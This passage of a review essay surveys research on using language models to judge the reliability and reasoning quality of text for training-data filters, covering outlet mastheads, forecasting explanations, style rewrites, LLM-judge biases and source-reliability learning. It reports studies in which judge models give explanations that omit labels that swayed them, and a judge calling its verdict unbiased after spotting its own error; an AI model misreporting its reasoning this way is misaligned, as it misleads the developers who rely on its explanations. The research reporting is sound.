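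Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assess 27 Italian news sites by the same procedure, which included reading the home page and up to two articles. The system identified every unreliable outlet but was less accurate on the reliable ones. The volunteers' ratings bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The researchers suggest that people think about content while models use statistical patterns, but the volunteers agreed with the expert ratings less than the system did. "Epistemia" describes a real risk, but the study shows only that the models' behaviour is consistent with it.

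### Reading the article or recognising the outlet

A simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that the models already know the outlets. When Loru and colleagues tested Gemini, its F1 was 0.78 with only a site's web address and 0.86 with the home page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with only the address and 0.79 with the home page, so the page barely helped it.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested the effect of the outlet separately from that of the article. They put the same six news articles under eight different mastheads and showed screenshots to models that can read images. They measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, favoured "Yes" by about 560 to 1 under the *New York Times* masthead and "No" by almost 100 to 1 under the *National Enquirer* masthead.

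They also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other using anonymous sources and sensational framing. For the same model, the outlet's reputation had about 1.8 times as much influence on the answer as the quality of the sourcing. On average, the model still leaned towards "Yes" for badly sourced articles from trusted outlets and towards "No" for well-sourced articles from distrusted ones. Across seven small models, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 and was above 1 in five of them.

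The wording of the question probably explains part of this, since it asks about the source, and an outlet's reputation is a sensible thing to consider when judging a source. When Liao and Cao instead asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the model's answers depended almost entirely on the article rather than the masthead. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the masthead's advantage by 89%. Developers can therefore greatly reduce the masthead's influence by asking about the text and removing the outlet's name. However, counting named sources is much easier than deciding whether they support the claim, and these results come from eight outlets and models with at most 14 billion parameters.

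*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested whether a system could judge an outlet's credibility without knowing its name. The researchers collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, split evenly among Media Bias/Fact Check's low, medium and high credibility groups. Llama 3.3 classified each article by factual accuracy, political bias, use of propaganda and honesty of headline. A decision tree, a trained sequence of yes-or-no questions, then used these results to predict each outlet's group, giving recent articles more weight.

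The system was right for 88% of the outlets, compared with about 33% for guessing. It did just as well on 60 outlets represented only by articles published after Llama 3.3's release, getting 92% right. Llama could not identify these outlets from the articles alone, so the system can agree with expert ratings without recognising the outlet.

But the system also used Google searches to check each article's claims, and the share of factually accurate articles was the most important feature in the decision tree. That makes it closer to a fact-checker than to a judge of reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right only 59% of the time, but it also had fewer articles to work with (at most five per outlet) and no training on the outlet ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the searches.

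Eldifrawi and colleagues also describe an audit by Yang and Menczer, who asked nine language models to rate news sites given only their names. The models' ratings correlated at about 0.50 with those of human experts but at 0.79 with one another. Several models can therefore differ from experts in the same way, and combining their ratings wouldn't correct this.

A model can even predict reliability ratings without reading any text. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026) used records of how Wikipedia's editors add and remove citations. From features such as how long a source stays in an article, their model predicted whether English Wikipedia's editors list the source as reliable, with a macro F1 of about 0.80 on two classes. A high score on outlet ratings is therefore poor evidence that a model can follow an argument.

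### Forecasts and the reasons behind them

Forecasting tournaments provide a better test because they judge forecasts against what happened rather than someone's opinion. Participants give the probability of an event, such as a change of government by a certain date, and often explain their reasons. Researchers measure accuracy with the Brier score, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

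Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 2,284 users of the forecasting website Good Judgment Open. They ranked them by accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty, and trained models to tell the best from the worst from the reasons they wrote for their forecasts. BERT, an early language model, was right 77% of the time about the top and bottom 200, and 65% of the time about the top and bottom 1,000. Guessing would be right half the time. A simple model that counted words and pairs of words was nearly as accurate, at 74% and 65%.

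The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 tokens compared with 47. They used more numbers, quoted more outside sources, expressed more uncertainty and wrote more about the past. These habits fit the definition of epistemic quality fairly well, but most of them are visible in single words and phrases, and a model can detect a phrase like "it is likely" without assessing whether the evidence supports the claim.

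Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, described 60 reasoning patterns, such as estimating from past frequencies, oversimplifying a complex situation, or showing extreme confidence. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on every pattern, and a statistical model combined the scores into one number. The main data were 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015.

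The researchers compared each individual forecast's Brier score with the crowd's. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30% chance and a forecaster gives it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster scores 0.01 and the crowd 0.09, so the forecaster does better by 0.08. If it happens, the forecaster scores 0.81 and the crowd 0.49, so the forecaster does worse by 0.32. Even if 10% was exactly right, the forecaster will do worse than the crowd one time in ten, which limits how well any judge of reasoning can predict the score of a single forecast. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of this luck.

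The table shows how each kind of score correlates with accuracy. The older text methods include word lists and a classifier that detects comparisons with similar past cases.

| Data | Score | Single forecasts | Forecasters' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tournament | GPT-4o's patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Main tournament | Older text methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Main tournament | Length (square root of word count) | below 0.01 | 0.24 |
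| Explanations with human ratings | GPT-4o's patterns | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Explanations with human ratings | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Later, separate study | GPT-4o's patterns | 0.16 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If scores and accuracy both followed a normal distribution, a forecast with an above-average score would have above-average accuracy about 56% of the time. For forecasters, the correlation of 0.51 gives 67%. Scoring one page at a time is like scoring a single forecast. A filter could get closer to the higher figure by averaging scores over everything an author or website has published, but it might then reject a good page from a poor source.

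Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 did so in the direction that theories of good judgement predict. In the combined score for single forecasts, the largest positive weight was on whether the explanation fitted the stated probability, and the largest negative weight was on extreme confidence. Both are close to one part of epistemic quality, which is how well confidence matches support.

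The scores were mostly useful for identifying bad forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy improved only slightly in the groups above that. The result supports slightly more than the weak claim that models can remove junk, because these forecasts were serious attempts to answer a question. It falls well short of supporting the strong claim, because the scores barely distinguished good forecasts from very good ones.

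There are two reasons to be careful with the main results. GPT-4o saw the probability as well as the explanation, so its scores don't come from wording alone. It may also have known how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, and could have marked down explanations that led to the wrong answer. The later study addresses the second problem because its data date from after the model's training, and the correlations fell only a little. It was also a fair test of the combined score on new questions, since that score had been fitted to the old tournament. But it tested only forecasts, so it gives no direct evidence about essays or news articles.

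The human raters were other forecasters, who scored explanations from 1 to 5 for their use of recommended forecasting methods. Their ratings correlated with length at 0.62, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. They seem to have given long answers too much credit, even though they had practised on the same questions. A filter trained to imitate such raters would probably learn to reward length. However, the raters were at a disadvantage against GPT-4o because they didn't see the probabilities, and in the later study human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model did.

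GPT-4o's scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When it scored each pattern separately instead of all 60 together, only about 60% of the scores stayed the same. Scoring cost about $0.007 per explanation. That is cheap for a tournament, but scoring a billion web pages would cost about $7 million, even if they were all as short as these explanations.

### Replications and peer reviews

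Scores for scientific papers can similarly be checked against whether the findings replicate. In *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the text of about a hundred psychology papers whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. The model then predicted replication results for other papers, from several disciplines, with an accuracy between 0.65 and 0.78. They report that this was comparable to prediction markets, in which experts bet on the results, and that the papers' text was more informative than their reported statistics.

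The lower end of that range may not be impressive. Only about 36% of the studies in the original replication project succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right about 64% of the time. Findings in cognitive psychology also replicated about twice as often as those in social psychology, so a model could improve its predictions just by identifying a study's field. Yang and colleagues looked for bias by topic and discipline and found none. But even a model without that bias might be recognising kinds of experiment that tend to fail, which is useful but different from judging whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion. The model is also much older than today's language models, so we can't infer from its accuracy how well they would do.

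Nobody tries to replicate most papers, so the available standard is other reviewers' opinions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. For papers in the *Nature* family of journals, an average of 31% of points overlapped between GPT-4 and a human reviewer, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. For a machine-learning conference, the figures were 39% and 35%. GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer about as often as another human did, but most points from either kind of reviewer had no match.

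Human decisions are an unreliable standard too. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5%. If the conference had repeated the process, about half the accepted papers would have been different. Acceptance depends a good deal on chance, so the earlier finding that Claude's scores for the reasoning in reviews were unrelated to acceptance is only weak evidence against the scores.

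A model can also agree with reviewers and still miss serious errors. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on human reviews, missed almost all the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted.

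## Changing the style while keeping the content

In the forecasting studies, the more accurate forecasters wrote longer explanations with more numbers, so a model could have recognised them by their style, their reasoning or both. A paired test can separate the two, because a model that judges reasoning should score a text the same after a rewrite that changes only its style.

A score difference caused by style matters because web pages vary in style. If only encyclopedic pages gain 0.3 points from their style, they will score higher than equally well-reasoned chatty pages, and the filter will keep too many encyclopedic pages and too few chatty ones. If every page gained 0.3 points, developers could raise the threshold by 0.3 and keep the same pages.

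### Web pages rewritten as encyclopedia articles

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran this test on classifiers that developers use to filter training text. They had an open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite a random sample of 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each document with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers, all of which rate educational value from 0 to 5.

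| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that newly pass at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the figures from the paper's main text. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the main text counts only documents that originally scored 2 or lower, and the abstract's figure may include others. The effect could be large with either figure. The mean original score is about 1.2 and most documents fail the threshold, so an extra 6% of all documents might add a lot to what the filter keeps.

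Rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in all 26 subject categories tested. In "Books and Literature", nearly three quarters of the rewritten documents scored above the median of the originals.

Some individual scores changed oddly. A review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewriting replaced "I" with "a user" and added a heading. A post inviting readers to write haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A classroom exercise on binary code, which was already educational, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

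Part of the increase may be justified. The prompt behind FineWeb-Edu's ratings gives credit for a clear and consistent writing style, and a tidy explanation is easier to teach from, so a classifier trained on those ratings should respond to style. This justifies some increase if the score is meant to measure educational value, but not if it is meant to measure epistemic quality, because neater presentation adds no evidence. It also doesn't explain why the rewritten tea review scores nearly 3, since the rewrite is no more relevant to school curricula than the original.

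The rewriting wasn't perfectly faithful either. The rewritten binary exercise ends with an extra sentence recommending it to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some errors and treat their figures as approximate.

To find out whether the classifiers or their training ratings were at fault, the researchers had three master's students each rate the same 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, so the classifiers probably score too high partly because they were trained on the language model's ratings. However, the researchers had picked documents with especially large shifts and then balanced the sample across the language model's scores. High scores were therefore much more common than in ordinary web text, and some of them would have been overestimates by chance,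 so the gap in a random sample is probably smaller.

### Misinformation detectors that learn tone

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how readily a classifier learns to rely on style, whereas a paired test measures how much style affects one that is already trained. They trained misinformation detectors on articles whose style predicted whether they were true, then reversed the pattern in the test set. For example, false articles might be formal and true ones informal in training, but the other way round in the test. A detector that relied only on tone would then get almost everything wrong, while one that checked the content would do about as well as before.

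The researchers had Llama 3 rewrite articles from 16 datasets to create these patterns. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, as one of their detectors. It averaged 80.2% accuracy under ordinary conditions but only 6.7% when they reversed tone, 6.4% when they reversed simple and complex wording, and 19.2% when they reversed positive and negative sentiment. It had evidently learned mostly style. Training on the sentiment version also raised its accuracy at classifying sentiment in unrelated texts by up to 26.7%.

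Patterns already in the datasets had less consistent effects. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, reversing the pattern reduced DeBERTa's accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0% for sentiment, from 85.4% to 70.7% for subjective or neutral style, and from 79.7% to 64.1% for topic. On some other datasets, its accuracy stayed the same or rose.

These conditions show what a classifier will learn if the training data allows it, and a reference set usually does differ from the rest of the web in tone and wording. But the conditions are deliberately extreme, so they don't measure how much a typical filter relies on style.

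Accuracy changed much less for two language models that the researchers prompted but did not train. Mistral's accuracy was 53.9% on the original articles and between 51.9% and 54.3% on those with altered sentiment, tone or wording. Llama 3's fell from 58.8% to between 52.6% and 56.9%. Neither model had trained on the datasets, so neither could have learned the datasets' shortcuts. But both were poor detectors even on the original articles, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

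### Citations, length and confident wording

Prompted judges also have biases. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven LLM judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10. They then added favourable or unfavourable cues without changing the facts or logic. Some cues were small changes to the prose, and others were notes attached to an unchanged answer, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful.

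Unfavourable cues had much larger effects than favourable ones. They lowered scores from GPT-4.1, the least affected judge, by 0.36 points on average, while favourable cues raised them by 0.02. For Llama-3.1-8B, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.85 and favourable cues raised them by 0.24. The averages for favourable cues leave out two kinds that tended to lower scores. One was a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful, which lowered Llama's scores by about 0.46, compared with 1.56 for a note that most had found it unhelpful. The only favourable cue that clearly raised Llama's scores, by about 0.78, was a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer.

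This suggests that such cues would more often make a filter reject good pages than accept bad ones. For example, it might reject a well-argued article because of the hostile comments underneath.

Inserting a plausible academic citation raised Llama's scores by only about 0.02 on average. Citations seem to matter much more when a judge chooses between two answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models pairs of answers in which the false one had some superficial advantage. In the authority pairs, for instance, the false answer cited invented studies and institutions while the true one was plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer; guessing would give about 50%.

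| Advantage of the false answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and named authorities | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

A lack of knowledge can't explain most of Claude's errors on citations, even though the two answers in a pair differ in content as well as style. The authority and confidence pairs both use questions from TruthfulQA, and Claude chose correctly in 99.0% of the confidence pairs. So it seems to have had the knowledge to answer most of the questions, but it still chose the false answer in about a fifth of the authority pairs.

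The high scores in the other rows are limited evidence that a judge would work well as a filter, because a judge that can get the right answer itself can pass without assessing the reasoning. *BiasScope* (2026) catalogues biases in LLM judges, including a tendency to favour correct conclusions with flawed reasoning over incorrect ones with valid logic. A judge with that bias would do very well on these pairs and still rate Mountains above Cooling. Confident wording might also influence a judge more on questions it can't answer itself.

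Confidence is also partly a matter of content, as the word "probably" in Cooling showed, so an ideal judge would ignore formatting but pay close attention to how confidently a text states its claims.

The reaction to citations could also be partly legitimate, since good references are evidence. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested this with four LLM judges by corrupting the reference list of one of two answers and leaving its text unchanged. The test covered cases where a judge had preferred that answer in both presentation orders. In 36% to 46% of cases, shuffling the words in the reference titles made the judge switch to the other answer in at least one order. Replacing the publication years with random wrong ones did so in 37% to 67%.

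The judges were thus paying attention to the references, but perhaps not to whether they were valid. For every judge, future years did less damage than wrong past years. A judge that was checking the references should have reacted most strongly to the future years, because they are obviously impossible.

### The same words from someone else

Changing the stated author is the cleanest form of the paired test, because the text itself stays the same. As we saw earlier, a newspaper's masthead can sway a model more than an article's sourcing does. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found a similar effect with individual authors. Four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no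 source and nine times with different sources, such as "a person from China" or another language model.

When the statements had no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and author model. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement dropped the most, by about 6% overall. On international politics, it dropped by 24%, compared with 14% for Grok 2 and 3% for o3-mini.

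In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The author's nationality has no bearing on whether the argument is good. However, the models were rating agreement, and a judge can disagree with a statement while recognising that it is well argued. Repeating the experiment with ratings of cogency would be more useful for building a filter.

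A model's explanation may also omit a label that influenced its judgment. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) labelled answers as coming from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, and as old or new. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled "expert" or "new", but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and instead justified the choice by the content. A developer who checked a filter by reading its explanations would probably miss this bias.

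### Profound nonsense and relevant paragraphs

Two older studies tested whether models mistake impressive language for substance. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the profundity of sentences such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us", which resemble our specimen text Coherence. People had given 30 such sentences an average of 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 gave them 3.70.

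GPT-4 also overrated ordinary and motivational statements by a similar amount, so its ratings may have been too high in general, not just for nonsense. A higher threshold would correct for that, but it wouldn't work for some of the smaller models, such as Vicuna, which overrated only the nonsense.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two web passages that disagreed on a contentious question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which passage's answer each model adopted. Adding scientific references or making other stylistic changes to a passage had little effect or made models less likely to adopt its answer. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made them considerably more likely to adopt it.

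Resisting the influence of style is therefore not enough, because these models relied on a different shortcut instead. When the researchers asked the models to rate the passages directly from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to which passages won. Both studies used GPT-4 and weaker models, so they are now useful mainly as designs for testing current models.

### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge what to ignore. Yin and colleagues added a warning about the specific bias to the prompt. They also tried self-review, in which the judge checks its first verdict for that bias and then decides again. These are the average rates of correct choices across their three models.

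| Advantage of the false answer | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and named authorities | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Greater length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

The warning worked best against citations but did not help against length or formatting. Self-review helped in every row, but with citations it corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its original verdict unbiased.

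Claude's accuracy on the authority pairs rose from 78.8% to 84.4% when Yin and colleagues named the bias in the prompt, but only to 80.8% when they told it to look for "any systematic bias". Listing the known biases worked as well on these pairs as naming the right one. A developer filtering web text could use such a list, but it would leave out any biases nobody has found yet.

A detailed rubric may help too, but only if it separates style from substance. FineWeb-Edu's prompt is detailed and still gives credit for writing style. A notice on idw, a German science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study recommends scoring evidence, logic, clarity and counterarguments separately. A filter could then leave out the clarity score. This advice is reasonable, but the notice doesn't report a test of it.

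Asking models to reason before giving a score has helped less than hoped. Xu and colleagues found that judges penalised unfavourable cues heavily and rewarded favourable ones only slightly, whether or not they reasoned first and whether or not the prompt told them to be strict. In the study of profound nonsense, step-by-step reasoning didn't bring GPT-4's ratings closer to people's, but including one to three rated examples in the prompt did.

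Another approach is to put every text into the same style before judging it. To protect their misinformation detectors, Wan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase, summarise or neutralise the articles before both training and testing. With the most effective of these rewrites, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 52.5% when tone was the shortcut, and from 19.2% to 45.4% when sentiment was. Rewriting stopped DeBERTa from being systematically wrong, but its accuracy remained far below its usual 80.2%. Where there was no strong shortcut to remove, rewriting lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

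Rewriting every web page with a language model would also require the computation that small classifiers avoid. And it could change the reasoning that the filter is supposed to judge. A summary of Zircon might leave out that the crystals take in hardly any lead, and the argument fails without that fact. A paraphrase of Coherence might turn it into something sensible.

If developers can inspect the judge's internal activations, they may be able to spot doubtful verdicts instead. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower the score the model gave. Given one case where the score had dropped and one where it hadn't, the classifier could tell which was which about 82% of the time on benchmarks it hadn't seen before. A language model that saw only the text was right 63% of the time. A developer could send the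 pages the classifier flags to a different judge.

Finally, developers could train the judge itself on two versions of each text that differ only in style, and reward it for giving both the same score. The judge might learn to ignore only the styles in its training data. Yin and colleagues saw a similar problem with RBD-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to detect four kinds of bias in judges' verdicts. On three new kinds of bias, its feedback made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases. The training would also need pairs that differ in substance, such as Zircon with and without its sentence about the steady decay of uranium. Otherwise, a judge could earn a perfect reward by giving every text the same score.

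## Do models learn during training which text to trust?

A language model might learn to do some filtering itself during training. Training rewards a model for absorbing whatever helps it predict the next token. If claims on Wikipedia help predict many other pages and claims on the message board 4chan don't, a model could learn to absorb more from pages that look like Wikipedia. It would then not need a separate classifier for its own training, but this wouldn't produce a list of good pages for others to use.

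### Random tags as signs of reliability

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn during training which text to trust. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. The first is definitions, which link an alias to a person and start with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. The second is questions and answers that use only the alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen".

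| Stage | Tag | Definition | Answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Don't fit Socrates |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, using the definition of xyz helps the model predict the answers about xyz, while using the definition of abc leads to mistakes. In the second stage, all the definitions are new and correct. This stage doesn't reward the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict definitions with either tag equally well. Yet when the researchers asked about the new people, the model answered better if the definition had the reliable tag. The tags are random strings, so the difference must come from the first stage.

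The researchers call the difference small but significant. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps because the task requires facts about famous people that small models don't know. It shrank as the researchers increased the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each weight update) and effectively disappeared when one batch held nearly all the data. But large batches also made the models worse at the whole task, which may be part of why the difference shrank.

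The researchers also asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. The gap between the two tags widened, but the model did best on definitions with a third, previously unseen tag. On this question, the first stage may have taught the model to disregard the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. The researchers could not explain the result, and it did not recur when they combined the two stages.

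In another version, each tag matched the quality of its definitions only 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though answers in the training data contradicted the false ones. This resembles the news experiments in which a masthead outweighed an article's sourcing, except that here the tag affected what the model learned, not just how it rated a page.

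Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a related test with named sources. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots in which two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that matched one outlet's. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, 92% when TechNews had been right about 75% of them, and 60% when the two outlets had been equally reliable. However, the model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

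*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats all these results as abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that a source is reliable. This account describes what the models do but not how training produces that behavior.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the gradients, the directions in which training should move a model's weights to reduce its error on a given text. If a definition and a question have similar gradients, training on the definition also improves the model's answer to the question. After the first stage, new definitions had gradients more similar to those of their questions when they carried the reliable tag than when they carried the unreliable one. Earlier theory suggests that small batches encourage this similarity, which would fit the batch-size result. However, one of the three measures of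 similarity showed either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

Another possibility is that the model stores every definition but retrieves mainly those with the reliable tag. To test this, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, but it couldn't identify which tag an alias's definition had used. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov (2024) therefore calls this hypothesis wrong or incomplete as stated. He also considers whether the model learned that the tags mean "is" and "isn't", but that wouldn't explain why the tags affect how it learns from new text.

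The main limitation is that the cue, a six-character string that almost perfectly predicts reliability, is much easier to learn from than anything on a real web page. The researchers used only toy datasets, and they also warn that widespread conspiracy theories could seem to confirm one another, which could lead a model to trust them.

### Source names and quality labels

A real page's closest equivalent to a tag is its web address. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much such a label could help a model store facts. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information about the people each model had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

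They then filled seven eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, the amount fell from about 100 million bits to 5 million. Longer training helped, but even with 1,000 exposures the model stored less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk.

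Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and removed it at 300 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

But the junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones. They were junk because each person appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When the researchers instead filled the seven eighths with variations on the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. The token therefore marked claims that recur, and a website that repeats the same few myths would also contain many of these.

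*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the practice of labelling training documents to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes such as the name of their source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on text labelled with web addresses did as well across nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without them did after 100 billion. Labels for a page's educational quality, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training.

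Surprisingly, the quality score didn't help, though it is the label closest to what a filter measures. Perhaps a model can already infer a page's educational level from its text, whereas the address adds information by linking the page to others from the same site. Even if this explanation is wrong, the benefit of an address isn't evidence that the model has learned to assess reasoning.

Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known grammars, so the researchers knew what a model had to infer. Models trained with labels did worse on short prompts and better on long ones. They were less able to work out the kind of text from a few words, presumably because the labels had supplied that information during training. A model that relies on labels might therefore be bad at judging a page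 without one.

### Truthful and untruthful groups of sources

Most training text has no label, so a model would have to recognise reliable sources by their writing. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that it does this by grouping them. For example, the BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that learns to represent this group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, can apply it to a subject it has never seen either outlet cover.

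A test of the idea used Alpaca, a small model from 2023, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 of about 0.65. Alpaca hadn't answered yet, so the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. By their own ratings, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 6.7%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. The questions have no facts in common, so the model can't have learned the right answers from the fine-tuning examples.

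The model may still have learned a shortcut. The researchers note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct answer. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 30.7%, so the evidence that the training transferred to the new set is much stronger for untruthful fine-tuning than for truthful fine-tuning.

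Joshi and colleagues also trained tiny models on arithmetic so that they could control what the training data contained. Each symbol had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one dataset, some sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every symbol, and others at most 20% of the time. In the other dataset, each of the main sources was truthful about different symbols. The researchers then tested the models on sources paired with a symbol those sources had never used in training.

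With the first dataset, the model completed equations truthfully for a truthful source and untruthfully for an untruthful one. With the second, it showed no clear pattern and gave untruthful answers even for the most truthful source. Grouping therefore works only if sources that are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others. A newspaper with careful political reporting and a credulous health section would be an exception.

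The experiment also shows that the model needs to learn very little about truth. The researchers chose the "true" meanings at random, and nothing in the equations showed that one group of sources was right, so the model could learn only which sources behave alike.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a related reason a model might keep track of truth, which is that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, 2.09% of the events were labeled "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both have the label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. So one false statement on a page makes another more likely, and a model can use this to improve its predictions.

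However, labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would contain a "certain-false" event. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in the same articles, which is weaker evidence that falsehoods also cluster.

### When true and false text compete

Sometimes documents give conflicting answers to the same question, with no differences in source or style to help tell which is right. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created this situation by training models from scratch on math problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, which were equally common and had the same format.

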